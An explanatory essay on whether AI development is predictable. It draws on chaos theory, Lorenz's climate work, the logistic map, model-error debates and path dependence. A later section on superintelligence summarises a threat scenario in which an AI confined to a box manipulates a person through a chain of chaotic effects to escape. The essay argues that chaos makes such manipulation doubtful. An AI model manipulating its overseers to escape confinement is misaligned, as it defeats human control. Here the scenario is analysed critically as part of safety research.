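# Chaos and Path Dependence in AI Development: Which Outcomes Depend on Chance Events and Which Follow Trends

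## The argument from chance events and the reply from climate

People who plan for the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) want to know how capable the systems will be in five or ten years, who will build the strongest ones, what will happen to jobs, and whether the technology could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. Forecasters have offered dates and probabilities for most of these outcomes. Critics answer that nobody can know, because the outcome depends on chance, including which company happens to be ahead at the critical time, which accidents occur, and what a few executives and officials decide.

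The usual reply is an analogy with climate science. Meteorologists can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next spring, but climate scientists can predict a good deal about average temperatures in the 2050s. Perhaps AI development is similar, and its broad features are fairly predictable even though the course of events is not. Both positions sound reasonable in general terms but become vague when someone tries to apply them.

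### The argument from chance

People rarely write the argument out, but it has roughly this form:

1. The outcomes of AI development that matter depend on particular events, such as one company's lead, an accident, or a decision by a few people.
2. Nobody can predict those events far enough ahead.
3. So nobody can predict the outcomes.

An outcome can depend on chance events and still be predictable. A casino's takings for the year depend on every spin of every wheel, since different spins would have produced a different total, but its accountant can predict the total quite well because the wheels favour the house and there are a great many spins. The argument from chance events needs a stronger kind of dependence, in which a different event would have changed the answer to the question being asked. One company's lead matters in this sense to who builds a system first, but it may not matter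 at all to whether anyone builds it.

An older argument, from the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), reaches a similar conclusion. Popper held that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no rational method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, so no one can predict the course of history. People cannot know today what they will only find out tomorrow. Masrani (2021), in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, used this argument against forecasts of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The argument seems to fit AI research closely, since that research is itself a growth of knowledge. But Popper allowed for predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. His premise most clearly rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, and it doesn't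 obviously rule out predicting that computer chips will get cheaper without knowing what engineers will invent to make them so.

### Three conclusions of increasing strength

The mildest conclusion people draw is that nobody can forecast the trajectory, the one sequence of events that will actually happen. This requires only that some events that shape the details are impossible to foresee, and hardly anyone disputes it. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would very probably kill everyone, decline to name a date. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site that accompanies their book, describes how the estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 to 2037 to 2033 in two years. People can still plan without knowing the date. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* starts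 from the view that the evidence cannot settle when AI will transform the world, and discusses how people should divide their efforts between preparing for early and late arrivals.

Concluding that nobody can put a probability on catastrophe is a bigger step, because we can often give good probabilities for events we can't predict, such as the roll of a die. That conclusion also requires that we have no good grounds for judging how likely each possible course of events is.

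Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) defend that extra premise in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster has three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past cases, as a car insurer does, but extinction by AI has none. The second is to use a trusted model. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of enormous asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones and some physics, but no such model exists for technological progress and its governance. The third is personal judgement, and estimates based on it vary widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

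A good track record can't show that these numbers are accurate either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a rival who also knows them but never gives a probability below 1%. The rival may overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Under the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the first forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better than the rival. Under the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

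This is a strong case against treating any particular figure as a measurement, but it has less to do with chance than it first appears. The problem Narayanan and Kapoor describe is missing evidence, which would remain a problem even if chance played no part in AI development. They also object only to using such forecasts in public policy, not to making them as an academic exercise. Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus, replies in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that stated probabilities at least let others track who gets AI progress right, and that they can be used alongside scenarios and other qualitative tools. Tracking accuracy works better for near-term progress than for extinction, where there are no results to check forecasts against.

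The most sweeping conclusion is that nobody can rely on any trend. To reach it, the missing-evidence premise must apply not just to one unprecedented event but to everything else, including quantities that have long records and depend on thousands of separate decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor don't support extending the premise that far, since they count car accident statistics as good enough for insurers. Masrani comes closer, arguing that physical laws hold everywhere and always while trends stop. A child who grows one foot in the first year and two in the second will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. But Masrani still allows some extrapolation and objects to carrying it arbitrarily far. However, people can miss the broad shape of a development as well as its details. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* gives the example of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Ten years before it appeared,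 many people probably didn't expect progress to be gradual enough for such a system to arrive well before AI could transform the world.

A person can accept that the trajectory of AI development is unforeseeable, refuse to give odds on extinction, and still trust a three-year forecast of computing costs. Much confusion comes from treating an argument that the trajectory is unforeseeable as if it also showed that no one can give odds on extinction or forecast computing costs.

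### What the climate reply needs

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has answered the same objection about climate, that scientists cannot predict it 50 years ahead if they cannot predict the weather a few weeks ahead. The IPCC's *What is the Relationship between Climate Change and Weather?* (2007) accepts that weather cannot be predicted that far ahead, because it is chaotic. Tiny differences in the starting state grow until they dominate the later state, as the meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered in the 1960s. A slightly different start might change the day a storm arrives or the path it takes, but the region's average temperature and rainfall over the period would still be about the same. The IPCC compares this to mortality. Nobody can predict the age at which a particular man will die, but the average for men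 in industrialised countries is about 75.

Scientists study such averages with an ensemble, a set of many runs of the same process from slightly different starts. Penn State's *Weather Forecasts End, But Climate Forecasts Continue* describes changing one input to a weather model from 87.100 to 87.009. The new forecast stays almost the same as the original for a few days, then diverges from it. After many such runs, no one can tell which will turn out right, but their average resembles the average weather over a few decades, provided the climate isn't changing fast.

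The climate changes only in response to a forcing, which is an outside driver that shifts the statistics of a system. Carbon dioxide is a forcing for climate, and investment in computing may be one for AI. The scientists' blog RealClimate distinguishes weather forecasting, which starts from today's state and follows it forward, from climate modelling, which mainly works out the effects of drivers such as greenhouse gases, sunlight and the Earth's orbit. A model that leaves out these drivers cannot predict what happens when they change.

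Carried over to AI, the reply has this form:

1. The feature in question is an aggregate: an average, a total or a frequency over many events.
2. Its value comes from drivers that stay stable, or change in foreseeable ways, whichever particular events happen.
3. So one can predict the feature without predicting the events.

Anyone who makes the climate reply concedes that they cannot predict the month in which a system will appear, which company will build it, or the order in which breakthroughs and accidents will come. The remaining claim still needs defending, because either premise could be false.

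Although the history of AI happens only once, unlike coin tosses or lifespans, it contains many companies, models, tests and months to average over, much as climatologists average over places and days. But human extinction can happen at most once, so its frequency can only be defined across an imagined ensemble of histories. Rare events are harder to estimate even in climate science, where researchers can actually run an ensemble of simulations. According to the IPCC's *Working Group I* report (2001), changes in the odds of localised extreme weather may take hundreds of runs to estimate, while large-scale, frequent events need far fewer.

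Masrani's objection is about the drivers. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had argued that predicting climate and predicting dangerous AI differ only in degree. Masrani replies that they differ in kind, because climate science rests on physical laws and AI forecasts rest on trends. The distinction matters, but it is less clear-cut than Masrani suggests. Scientists can use physics to calculate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but how much people will emit depends on politics and economics. A climate projection for 2100 is therefore conditional on emissions, and Popper allowed conditional predictions. An AI forecaster can similarly try to predict roughly how much capability a given amount of spending on computing will produce. The forecaster then needs evidence that the link between computing and capability is steady enough to play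 the role that physics plays for climate, and that the spending doesn't itself depend on a few events.

Climate is also less predictable than the reply usually suggests. The IPCC's *Predictability in a Chaotic System* (2001) warns that parts of the climate system are chaotic, that some feedbacks could switch between damping and amplifying a change, and that large, rapid "surprises" may occur.

### Is the course already fixed?

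Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), three founders of Mechanize, a company that works towards automating all jobs, make a bold case for predictability in *The future of AI is already written*, published in October 2025. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, already fixed the future course of civilization. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can slow but not keep from the valley floor. Their evidence is that separate inventors often invent the same thing at about the same time, and that isolated civilizations developed similar technologies. They conclude that AI systems that replace human workers outright will come, because they will outcompete tools that merely help people.

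They deal with apparent counterexamples by asking what a society loses when it forgoes a technology. The United States could nearly give up nuclear power because coal, oil and gas could replace it. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. The world has so far declined to pursue human cloning, but cloning would take decades or centuries to yield a competitive advantage, so they think a generation of restraint proves little.

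This thesis claims much more than the climate reply. Barnett and colleagues expect roughly the same technologies "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", while climate scientists don't try to predict the order of events. The valley floor is also an endpoint where all courses converge, rather than an average, and no date is given for reaching it. That makes the thesis hard to test, since a ban that held for fifty years would count as a delay rather than as evidence against it.

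The opposite view is that a few decisive moments send history down different branches. Most days and most people change little, but occasionally one person's judgement matters for generations, as when a Soviet officer in 1983 concluded that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. People who hold this view can still accept that the transistor had to come before the microprocessor. They disagree with the other side about whether histories that split at such moments later converge. This matters for the climate reply, because averaging works well when many small influences partly cancel, and badly when a few large ones decide the total.

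Luke Drago makes a related argument against Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*. Drago accepts that inventions build on earlier ones but thinks people choose which to pursue at any given stage, and traces the present AI boom to choices such as Google's publication of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Drago also points out that the Mechanize essay starts with a claim about technologies in general and ends with one about only those that offer an overwhelming advantage. If observers judge the size of the advantage by whether the technology arrived, no case could count against the thesis. The narrower claim can survive this objection if someone measures the advantage independently.

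Drago's most useful point for AI is about path dependence, which means that early events affect the long-run result and later events don't erase the difference. Ordinary people need an income to buy tools that help them work. If automation takes enough of their jobs before these tools become competitive, the market for the tools may shrink so much that they never do. In that case, AI development has more than one possible long-run outcome, and early events determine which one it reaches.

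Both essays come from people with a stake in the debate. The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to join the company, and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to serve individual users. Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* observes more generally that AI companies gain when the public sees their technology as inevitable. These interests are a reason to examine the premises on both sides closely, though they don't make any of the premises false.

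### Rival pictures of history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace much of the disagreement about AI among informed people to different beliefs about how technology changes over time. They distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, from "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, and weak ones consider it likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range predictions but expect a different trajectory, while strong skeptics think such predictions are worthless or at least a poor use of time. By this classification, the Mechanize founders are strong transformationalists, and someone who trusts no trend is a strong skeptic.

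According to Fisher and Severini, three questions divide the camps: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether we would recognise it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology will grow exponentially, steadily or hardly at all. They argue that no answer to these questions can be proved scientifically. Their best illustration is the long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who sees accelerating growth in the record of human progress, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who sees the middle of an S-curve that will level off. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so it is hard to tell from the record so far which of them is right.

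However, Fisher and Severini may give up on evidence too soon. They report that Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%. In the United States it now stands at about 92% and is still rising. Modis offered the figure as notional, but it was specific enough to be proved wrong. Anyone can check a record of such forecasts against what happened. This can show which kinds of trend have held up over five or ten years, though not where technology is heading in the very long run.

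Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes the same division as a difference in method. Some researchers look for general laws and measurable trends. Others study singular events, and more readily notice when a trend reverses or one catastrophe permanently changes a society. Jedlička regards the approaches as complementary, which seems right, since each group of researchers notices things the other misses.

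Unlike weather and climate, AI development is driven partly by what people expect of it. Fisher and Severini point out that firms and governments that believe human-level AI is inevitable feel pressure to build it first, and so help to bring it about. Jedlička compares such effects to a bank run, where a rumour of failure can ruin a sound bank. A frightening forecast can also lead people to prevent what it describes.

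These arguments don't settle whether AI development as a whole is predictable, and that question is probably too broad to have an answer. A feature of AI development is trajectory-like if nobody can predict it without knowing which particular events occur, and climate-like if people can predict its trend or long-run statistics without that knowledge. The name of the leading company may be trajectory-like and the cost of a given capability climate-like, while the chance of a catastrophe might depend on which of several courses the world has already entered. For each feature, we need evidence about whether it would have come out much the same if the particular events had gone differently and, if not, whether the difference would have faded or lasted.

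## How chaotic systems can have predictable statistics

The climate reply assumes that people can sometimes predict a system's averages even when its course is unpredictable. Mathematicians can prove this for a few simple systems. Following one such proof helps show what must be true for the idea to apply to something as complicated as the climate or the AI industry.

### How small errors grow

Lorenz discovered chaos in a weather model by accident in 1961. The American Institute of Physics' *Chaos in the Atmosphere* (2024), a history by Spencer Weart, describes how Lorenz wanted to repeat part of a simple computer simulation of the weather. The computer worked to six decimal places, but he typed in numbers from a printout that gave only three. After about a month of simulated time, the new weather was quite different from the old.

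Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions. As long as an error is small, it grows by about the same factor in each period, like a debt at compound interest:

error = initial error × 2^(time ÷ doubling time)

Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, used computer models run from slightly different starting states to estimate that errors in forecasts of the atmosphere double every two to four days. If the doubling time is three days, a temperature error of one degree grows to two degrees after three days, four after six and eight after nine. Errors eventually stop doubling and level off at the size they would have if the forecast were a realistic state of the atmosphere picked at random.

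Errors in the large weather patterns double every three days, so halving the initial error extends a forecast by only three days, and measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend it by about a month. Lorenz thought even that was out of reach, because models can't represent the smallest motions of the air. Errors in those motions reach full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they cause errors of about one degree and one metre per second in the large patterns, however accurately people measured those patterns. Lorenz concluded that day-to-day weather could never be forecast more than a few weeks ahead.

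In other systems the limit comes much sooner. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the next. Because the disks are round, two balls on slightly different paths bounce off at different angles, and the gap between them widens as they travel to the next disk. If R is the radius and L the distance between disks, each bounce multiplies the gap by at least 2L/R, which here is 5. An error in the ball's sideways position the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in twelve bounces. The gap is then 2.4 cm, so if one ball would hit the centre of the next disk, the other would miss it. No one can predict the ball's path beyond about twelve bounces, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from measuring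 its position more precisely without making its velocity less certain.

### A chaotic system with an exact solution

We can work out the long-run averages of some simple chaotic systems by hand, though nobody can do this for the atmosphere. One such system starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Rules of this form can roughly model an animal population, where x is the population as a share of the most its habitat can hold.

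A start at 0.3 leads to 0.84, then 0.5376, then 0.9943, then 0.0225. A start at 0.3000001, which is one ten-millionth higher, gives almost the same numbers for a while:

| Step | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.3000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0434 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.174 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.877 |
| 21 | 0.219 | 0.431 |
| 22 | 0.685 | 0.981 |
| 23 | 0.863 | 0.075 |

By step 23 one population is near its maximum and the other has nearly died out. To see why, write x as sin²(πθ), where θ lies between 0 and 1. Since sin 2a = 2 sin a cos a,

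4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ) = sin²(2πθ).

So each step doubles θ. We can drop the whole-number part of the result, because sin²(πθ) repeats whenever θ goes up by 1. Doubling θ also doubles any error in it. Doubling 23 times multiplies an error by about 8.4 million, so a difference of one ten-millionth grows to roughly the size of the whole range in 23 steps.

The same doubling also gives the averages. Doubling θ in binary moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole number removes the digit that crossed the point. After 23 steps the first 23 digits are gone, and the position depends entirely on later digits, which nobody had measured. But the mathematician Émile Borel proved in 1909 that in almost every number, each pattern of binary digits appears as often in the long run as it would in tosses of a fair coin. θ therefore spends equal amounts of time in equal stretches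 of the range from 0 to 1.

Now we can find how often x is below 0.25. This happens when sin(πθ) is below 0.5, which means that θ is either less than 1/6 or more than 5/6. Those two stretches make up a third of the range, so x spends a third of its time below 0.25. More generally, the share of time that x spends below any level a is

(2/π) × arcsin(√a),

a formula that statisticians call the arcsine distribution. With a = 0.25, the square root is 0.5, the arcsine of 0.5 is π/6, and the share is again one third. There are exceptions, such as a start at exactly 0.75, which the rule turns into 0.75 again for ever. But they are so rare that someone who picked a start at random would have no chance of hitting one.

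The stretching that spoils the forecast of each step also makes the long-run share of steps below 0.25 reliable, because it carries nearly every starting point across the whole range. The run still has to be long enough. The share typically misses one third by about five percentage points in a run of 100 steps, and by about half a point in a run of 10,000. An ensemble of runs gives the same answer. If we start a thousand runs within a ten-millionth of each other, about a third of them will be below 0.25 after thirty steps.

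### Predictions of the first and second kind

Lorenz's 1975 paper distinguishes two kinds of climate prediction that people often confuse. A prediction of the first kind follows the climate's statistics through time, for example to determine whether the next winter or the next century will be colder than this one. A prediction of the second kind describes how the statistics would differ under different conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. To turn it into a forecast for a particular date, someone would also have to predict that the carbon dioxide will have doubled by then. Lorenz thought that people worried about the next century would want the first kind of prediction but might have to settle for the second.

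The population rule illustrates the difference. Suppose the 4 in it becomes a 2. Any population that starts between 0 and 1 then settles at 0.5, and the long-run share of time it spends below 0.25 falls from a third to zero. Someone who knew the rule could work out this change in a minute, but someone with only an endless record of the old populations would still predict a third.

Similarly, the warming trend in a climate forecast comes from the forcing, since averaging can't produce a trend by itself. *Lorenz validated* (2016), a critical post on Judith Curry's climate blog, quotes a description of a study that ran the Community Earth System Model 30 times, with the same history of forcing but a slightly different starting state of the atmosphere each time. The post's author is baffled by the researchers' claim that averaging the runs removes natural variability and leaves only the warming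 trend attributed to people.

But the natural ups and downs come at different times in different runs, so averaging 30 independent runs shrinks them by a factor of about five and a half. The forcing is the same in every run, so its effect remains. If the researchers had held the forcing constant, the same averaging would have produced a nearly flat line. The critic is right that the average also keeps any error that all 30 runs share, and that separating human influence from that of volcanoes and the sun takes a further comparison.

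Evidence that doesn't depend on computer models also suggests that the climate is unlikely to drift far by itself. According to the American Institute of Physics history, the climate has responded quite regularly to changes in sunlight over millions of years, and weather patterns returned to normal within a few years after gigantic volcanic eruptions. As for the models, any decent one with plausible starting conditions and rising greenhouse gases predicted warming on the global scale.

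Results for particular regions were much less consistent. Around 2018, developers upgrading a major climate model found that in many runs ice covered the Labrador Sea, off north-eastern Canada, to an extent that has never happened. They avoided the problem by choosing starting conditions that gave realistic ice. Weart suspects that they had found a real butterfly effect, and that slightly different weather in 1850 would have frozen the actual sea too. So global warming may be climate-like even though the ice on one sea over the same period is trajectory-like.

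Averages, too, can be predicted only so far ahead. Lorenz warned that averaging a series that never repeats doesn't make it periodic, so the theory that rules out weather forecasts at unlimited range also rules out such forecasts of average climate. The limit may be further off for averages over longer periods. Lorenz thought it conceivable that annual averages could be predicted two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. Parts of the system that change slowly, such as sea temperatures and ice sheets, also make longer forecasts possible. A forecast that the next ice age won't arrive within a hundred years will almost surely be right.

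But this persistence makes the second kind of prediction harder. If the sea stays unusually warm for ten years, the weather of those years is a poor sample of normal weather. Scientists who want to know the effect of extra carbon dioxide then have to run their simulations for much longer than ten years, or they may mistake a warm spell for that effect. A few years of data from a single AI investment boom could mislead people in the same way.

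### What a climate-like prediction needs

Anyone who predicts averages in this way has to know the forcing, or at least state their assumptions about it. Lorenz noted that if the forcing follows no regular cycle, nobody can predict it or its effects at very long range.

The forecaster also needs a long enough record or a true ensemble. Weather varies widely under any one set of conditions, and Lorenz expected the averages under two different sets to differ by much less, so a small sample can easily misstate the difference. The 30 climate runs were a true ensemble because chance affected each one separately. Thirty AI companies observed in the same years would not be one, because they share investors, chip suppliers and published research, so one shock can hit them all at once.

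Even a large ensemble is no use without an adequate model of how the forcing affects the statistics. Lorenz cautioned that a formula can fit the existing data well and fail outside their range. For example, all standard measurements of the atmosphere come from a warm period between ice ages, so the relationships in them may not hold during an ice age. The calculation with 4x(1 − x) also relied on the system having the same long-run statistics from nearly every starting value, which isn't true of all systems.

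### When the equations are slightly wrong

Scientists almost never know the exact rule, which we had in the worked example, and philosophers of science disagree about how much a slightly wrong equation can harm predictions. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) explores this with the same rule, used as a model of fish in a pond. An apprentice believes that the fish population follows x → 4x(1 − x), but the true rule is slightly different. The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 over a single step.

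The apprentice knows about sensitive dependence, so instead of making one forecast he follows 1,024 possible starting populations and reports probabilities. After two and four steps, his probabilities are close to the true ones. After eight steps, the two distributions barely overlap, and he gives almost no chance to what actually happens. When Frigg and colleagues repeated the calculation from 2,048 different starts, the apprentice's probabilities at step eight were close to the true ones in only about a quarter of cases.

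He then opens a casino with £1 million and takes bets on the population four steps ahead, where his forecasts look good. Nine gamblers who know no more than he does each bet on outcomes within a particular range of his stated probabilities. The casino goes bankrupt within 40 rounds in all 2,048 repeats, and usually within a few, because he sometimes offers long odds on likely events. In one test he stays in business by setting the odds as if every outcome were at least 20% likely. So someone with a faulty model can sensibly refuse to go below a fixed probability, as Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary rival did.

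Frigg and colleagues call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect. Thompson (2014) summarised it on a poster, saying that however close people get to the correct equations, their solutions may still not be close to the correct ones. Giving probabilities instead of a single forecast, the usual remedy for chaos, doesn't help here because the probabilities are wrong too. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for quantitative prediction has to show that the model is safe from this effect. The projections they criticise include some as detailed as the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080, but they say explicitly that they don't doubt human-caused climate change.

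In Frigg and colleagues' example, long-run averages are more accurate than the eight-step forecasts. By steps 16 and 32, the apprentice's probabilities and the true ones look alike again, and both look rather like the arcsine distribution. Frigg and colleagues warn that this won't happen with every pair of equations, and it is easy to find a case that supports them. If we replace the 4 in the rule with 3.82, the population fluctuates chaotically and is often between 0.5 and 0.9. With 3.84, it settles into a cycle of three values, about 0.15, 0.49 and 0.96, and is never in that range again. An error of half a percent in the constant would therefore ruin even a very long-run forecast of how often the population is between 0.5 and 0.9.

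Cases like this show that small errors can be disastrous, but not how often they are. Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, reply that Frigg and colleagues argue by analogy, that many of the models climate scientists use differ from the example in important ways, and that most of the claims are overstated. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, object to counting two rules as close because they give similar answers after one step. Mixing a small enough amount of any function into 4x(1 − x) produces a rule that passes that test. Rules that pass can therefore behave in almost any way, and there is no reason to expect realistic modelling errors to resemble the one in the pond. There is reason to expect the butterfly effect in practice, however, because small measurement errors are normal and nearly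 all of them grow.

Frigg and colleagues had also appealed to theorems about structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if every small enough change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its trajectories the same. Many systems don't have this property. But Nabergall and colleagues point out that a system can lack it because of just one of the infinitely many possible small changes, and even that change may produce only tiny errors. They give the solar system as an example of a structurally unstable system that astronomers predict very well.

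Nabergall and colleagues agree that errors in a model sometimes matter more than errors in the starting data. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached land in 2012, the European weather model correctly forecast that the storm would head for New York, while the American model forecast that it would go out to sea. A model that left out the chemistry that caused the ozone hole could not have predicted it, no matter how many times it was run from different starting data. But climate scientists find that small changes to their models, such as adjusting a parameter, usually make little difference to the average climate. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that people have to examine the evidence for each model separately.

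In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) maintain that these criticisms fail. Judging by the pond example, Nabergall and colleagues seem right that one specially constructed error can't discredit nonlinear models in general. But their case-by-case approach is harder to apply to AI than to climate, because AI forecasters have to rely largely on past trends.

### Chaos and the limits of superintelligence

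The pinball calculation is part of a larger argument about what AI could ever do. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that some tasks put a low limit on performance, even for a superintelligence, which it defines as something with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Predicting chaotic systems is one such task, because extending a forecast by each further interval requires several times more precise data. This argument disputes the frequent assumption that a superintelligence would far surpass humans at nearly everything. Heninger and Johnson accept that it could predict the statistics of simple chaotic systems, perhaps better than we can, but not reliably where those statistics change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

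AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that chaos may make some human behaviour unpredictable, since single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate someone precisely over a long period. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how far chaos in neurons affects what people do. It describes a scenario in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, which sets off a chain of events that no human could understand. Chaos is a good reason to doubt this scenario, because the AI would have to plan the whole chain in advance with no chance to correct it.

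Most plans allow corrections. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* objects that intelligence is about steering events towards intended outcomes, and that expert pinball players do this by keeping the ball where they can control it. Heninger similarly observes that professionals catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them. He sees this as support for a ceiling on skill, because the players have to avoid the chaotic part of the table. But they score very well this way, so a limit on predicting the ball doesn't impose a comparable limit on the score.

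Even among the disks, a fast enough controller could steer the ball without long forecasts. Suppose a camera can locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and a magnet can correct its path after every bounce. The error then grows fivefold, to half a millimetre, before the next correction reduces it again, so the controller can keep the ball bouncing indefinitely. Sensitivity also helps the controller in one way, because a nudge of a twentieth of a millimetre moves the ball about three centimetres four bounces later. The controller does need frequent information and the ability to act on it, and the AI in the box has neither.

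Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos might make human-level AI harder to build. Copying a human brain in software gives an upper bound on the difficulty, and chaos could make such a copy far harder, or even impossible. Another commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience* doubts this, arguing that if chaos does anything useful in the brain, a random number generator could do the same for a program. The commenter grants that chaos may prevent anyone from forecasting a particular person's exact thoughts days ahead, but considers it crazy to expect that anyway. This seems right, since engineers who want a system that reasons as well as a person don't need to predict any one person's thoughts, just as climate modellers don't need to predict the weather on a particular day.

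Steering can also make a chaotic system easier for outsiders to predict. Nobody can predict where a freely bouncing pinball will be after twenty bounces, but if a professional is playing, an observer can be fairly confident of a high score. Companies and governments steer AI development too, and some of its results may be predictable because people keep pursuing them and correcting for setbacks. This works only while the people steering want the same thing and can respond before small setbacks grow.

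## How path dependence can change the statistics themselves

Nearly every starting value of the rule 4x(1 − x) leads to the same averages, but in other systems the averages depend on the starting point or on early events. The climate reply addresses only the objection that small errors grow, so it doesn't cover these cases. Path dependence is a separate problem that can arise with or without chaos.

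### Systems with more than one possible climate

Lorenz raised this problem for the climate in his 1968 paper *Climatic Determinism* (abstract on the climate blog Science of Doom). Scientists often assumed that the laws of physics, along with outside conditions such as sunlight, allow the Earth only one climate. In 1975 Lorenz still thought nobody knew whether this was true.

He called a system transitive if it has only one possible set of long-run statistics, and intransitive if it has two or more. In an intransitive system, chance may determine which climate prevails, and that climate then lasts forever. Both kinds occur in laboratory experiments that imitate the atmosphere with a rotating, unevenly heated pan of water.

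An almost intransitive system has only one set of statistics in the very long run, but it can keep to one pattern of behaviour for a long time before switching to another. Lorenz conjectured that the alternation of ice ages and warm periods was an example. Ice reflects more sunlight than bare ground or open water, which helps a frozen Earth stay cold and a warm Earth stay warm. Some of the simplest climate models of the time had two steady states, one resembling an ice age and the other today's climate. Scientists now link the timing of ice ages to slow changes in the Earth's orbit, so external forcing at least partly explains the alternation.

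In 1976 Lorenz, in *Nondeterministic Theories of Climatic Change*, illustrated all three kinds of system with a simple equation. We can do the same with the rule x → k(3x − 4x³), where x starts between −0.866 and 0.866 and k is a constant:

| k | What x does | Lorenz's term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is positive half the time, from nearly every start | Transitive |
| 0.867 | It keeps the same sign for roughly 50 steps at a time, but is positive half the time in the long run | Almost intransitive |
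| 0.866 | It keeps the sign it started with for ever | Intransitive |

The reason is that 3x − 4x³ equals x(3 − 4x²), which is positive and at most 1 for any x between 0 and 0.86603. If k is 0.866, a positive x can't rise above 0.866, so it can't turn negative. If k is 0.867, x occasionally lands between 0.86603 and 0.867, and the next value is negative. Changing k by about a tenth of a percent therefore determines whether the starting sign matters for fifty steps or forever. Lorenz warned that simple climate models have the same weakness, because the right values of their constants are often uncertain.

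All three versions are chaotic, but averaging works differently in each. Suppose k is 0.866 and a forecaster starts a thousand runs within a ten-millionth of 0.3. The runs soon separate, but they all have the same long-run average. Runs that start near −0.3 have the opposite average, so a forecaster who saw only the first thousand runs could mistake their average for a fixed property of the system. An ensemble of slightly different starts shows only the climate that the system is already in. Even a prediction of the second kind, about the effect of changed conditions, has no single answer if the new conditions allow two climates.

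Lorenz (1990), in *Can chaos and intransitivity lead to interannual variability?*, came to think that the real climate is unlikely to be intransitive, because the seasons keep disturbing it. In a very simple model of the atmosphere kept in permanent summer, the westerly winds settled into either weak or strong oscillations and stayed that way. In permanent winter, the winds were chaotic. When the seasons alternated, some summers had weak oscillations and others had strong ones. A large enough disturbance can therefore move a system out of a state it would otherwise never leave, so the effects of an early event can last a long time and still end.

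### Coin tosses and the Pólya urn

Path dependence doesn't require different starting points. The standard illustration is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

If we toss a fair coin 10,000 times, the share of heads has a standard deviation of 0.005, so it will be within one percentage point of 50% about 95% of the time. After 10,000 draws from the urn, the share of red is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.29.

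To see why, take the first three draws. The chance of red, red, blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The chance of red, blue, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The order never matters, because the same numbers appear above and below the line in a different sequence. In general, any particular sequence of n draws with r reds has probability

r! × (n − r)! ÷ (n + 1)!

and there are n! ÷ (r! × (n − r)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1) for every value of r. After three draws, no reds, one red, two reds and three reds each have a probability of a quarter, and after 10,000 draws all 10,001 possible totals are equally likely.

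The first draw moves the red share from a half to either a third or two thirds, while the thousandth draw can move it by only a tenth of a percentage point. Later draws also don't tend to undo the early ones. If two thirds of the balls are red, the next draw has a two-thirds chance of being red, which keeps the expected share at two thirds.

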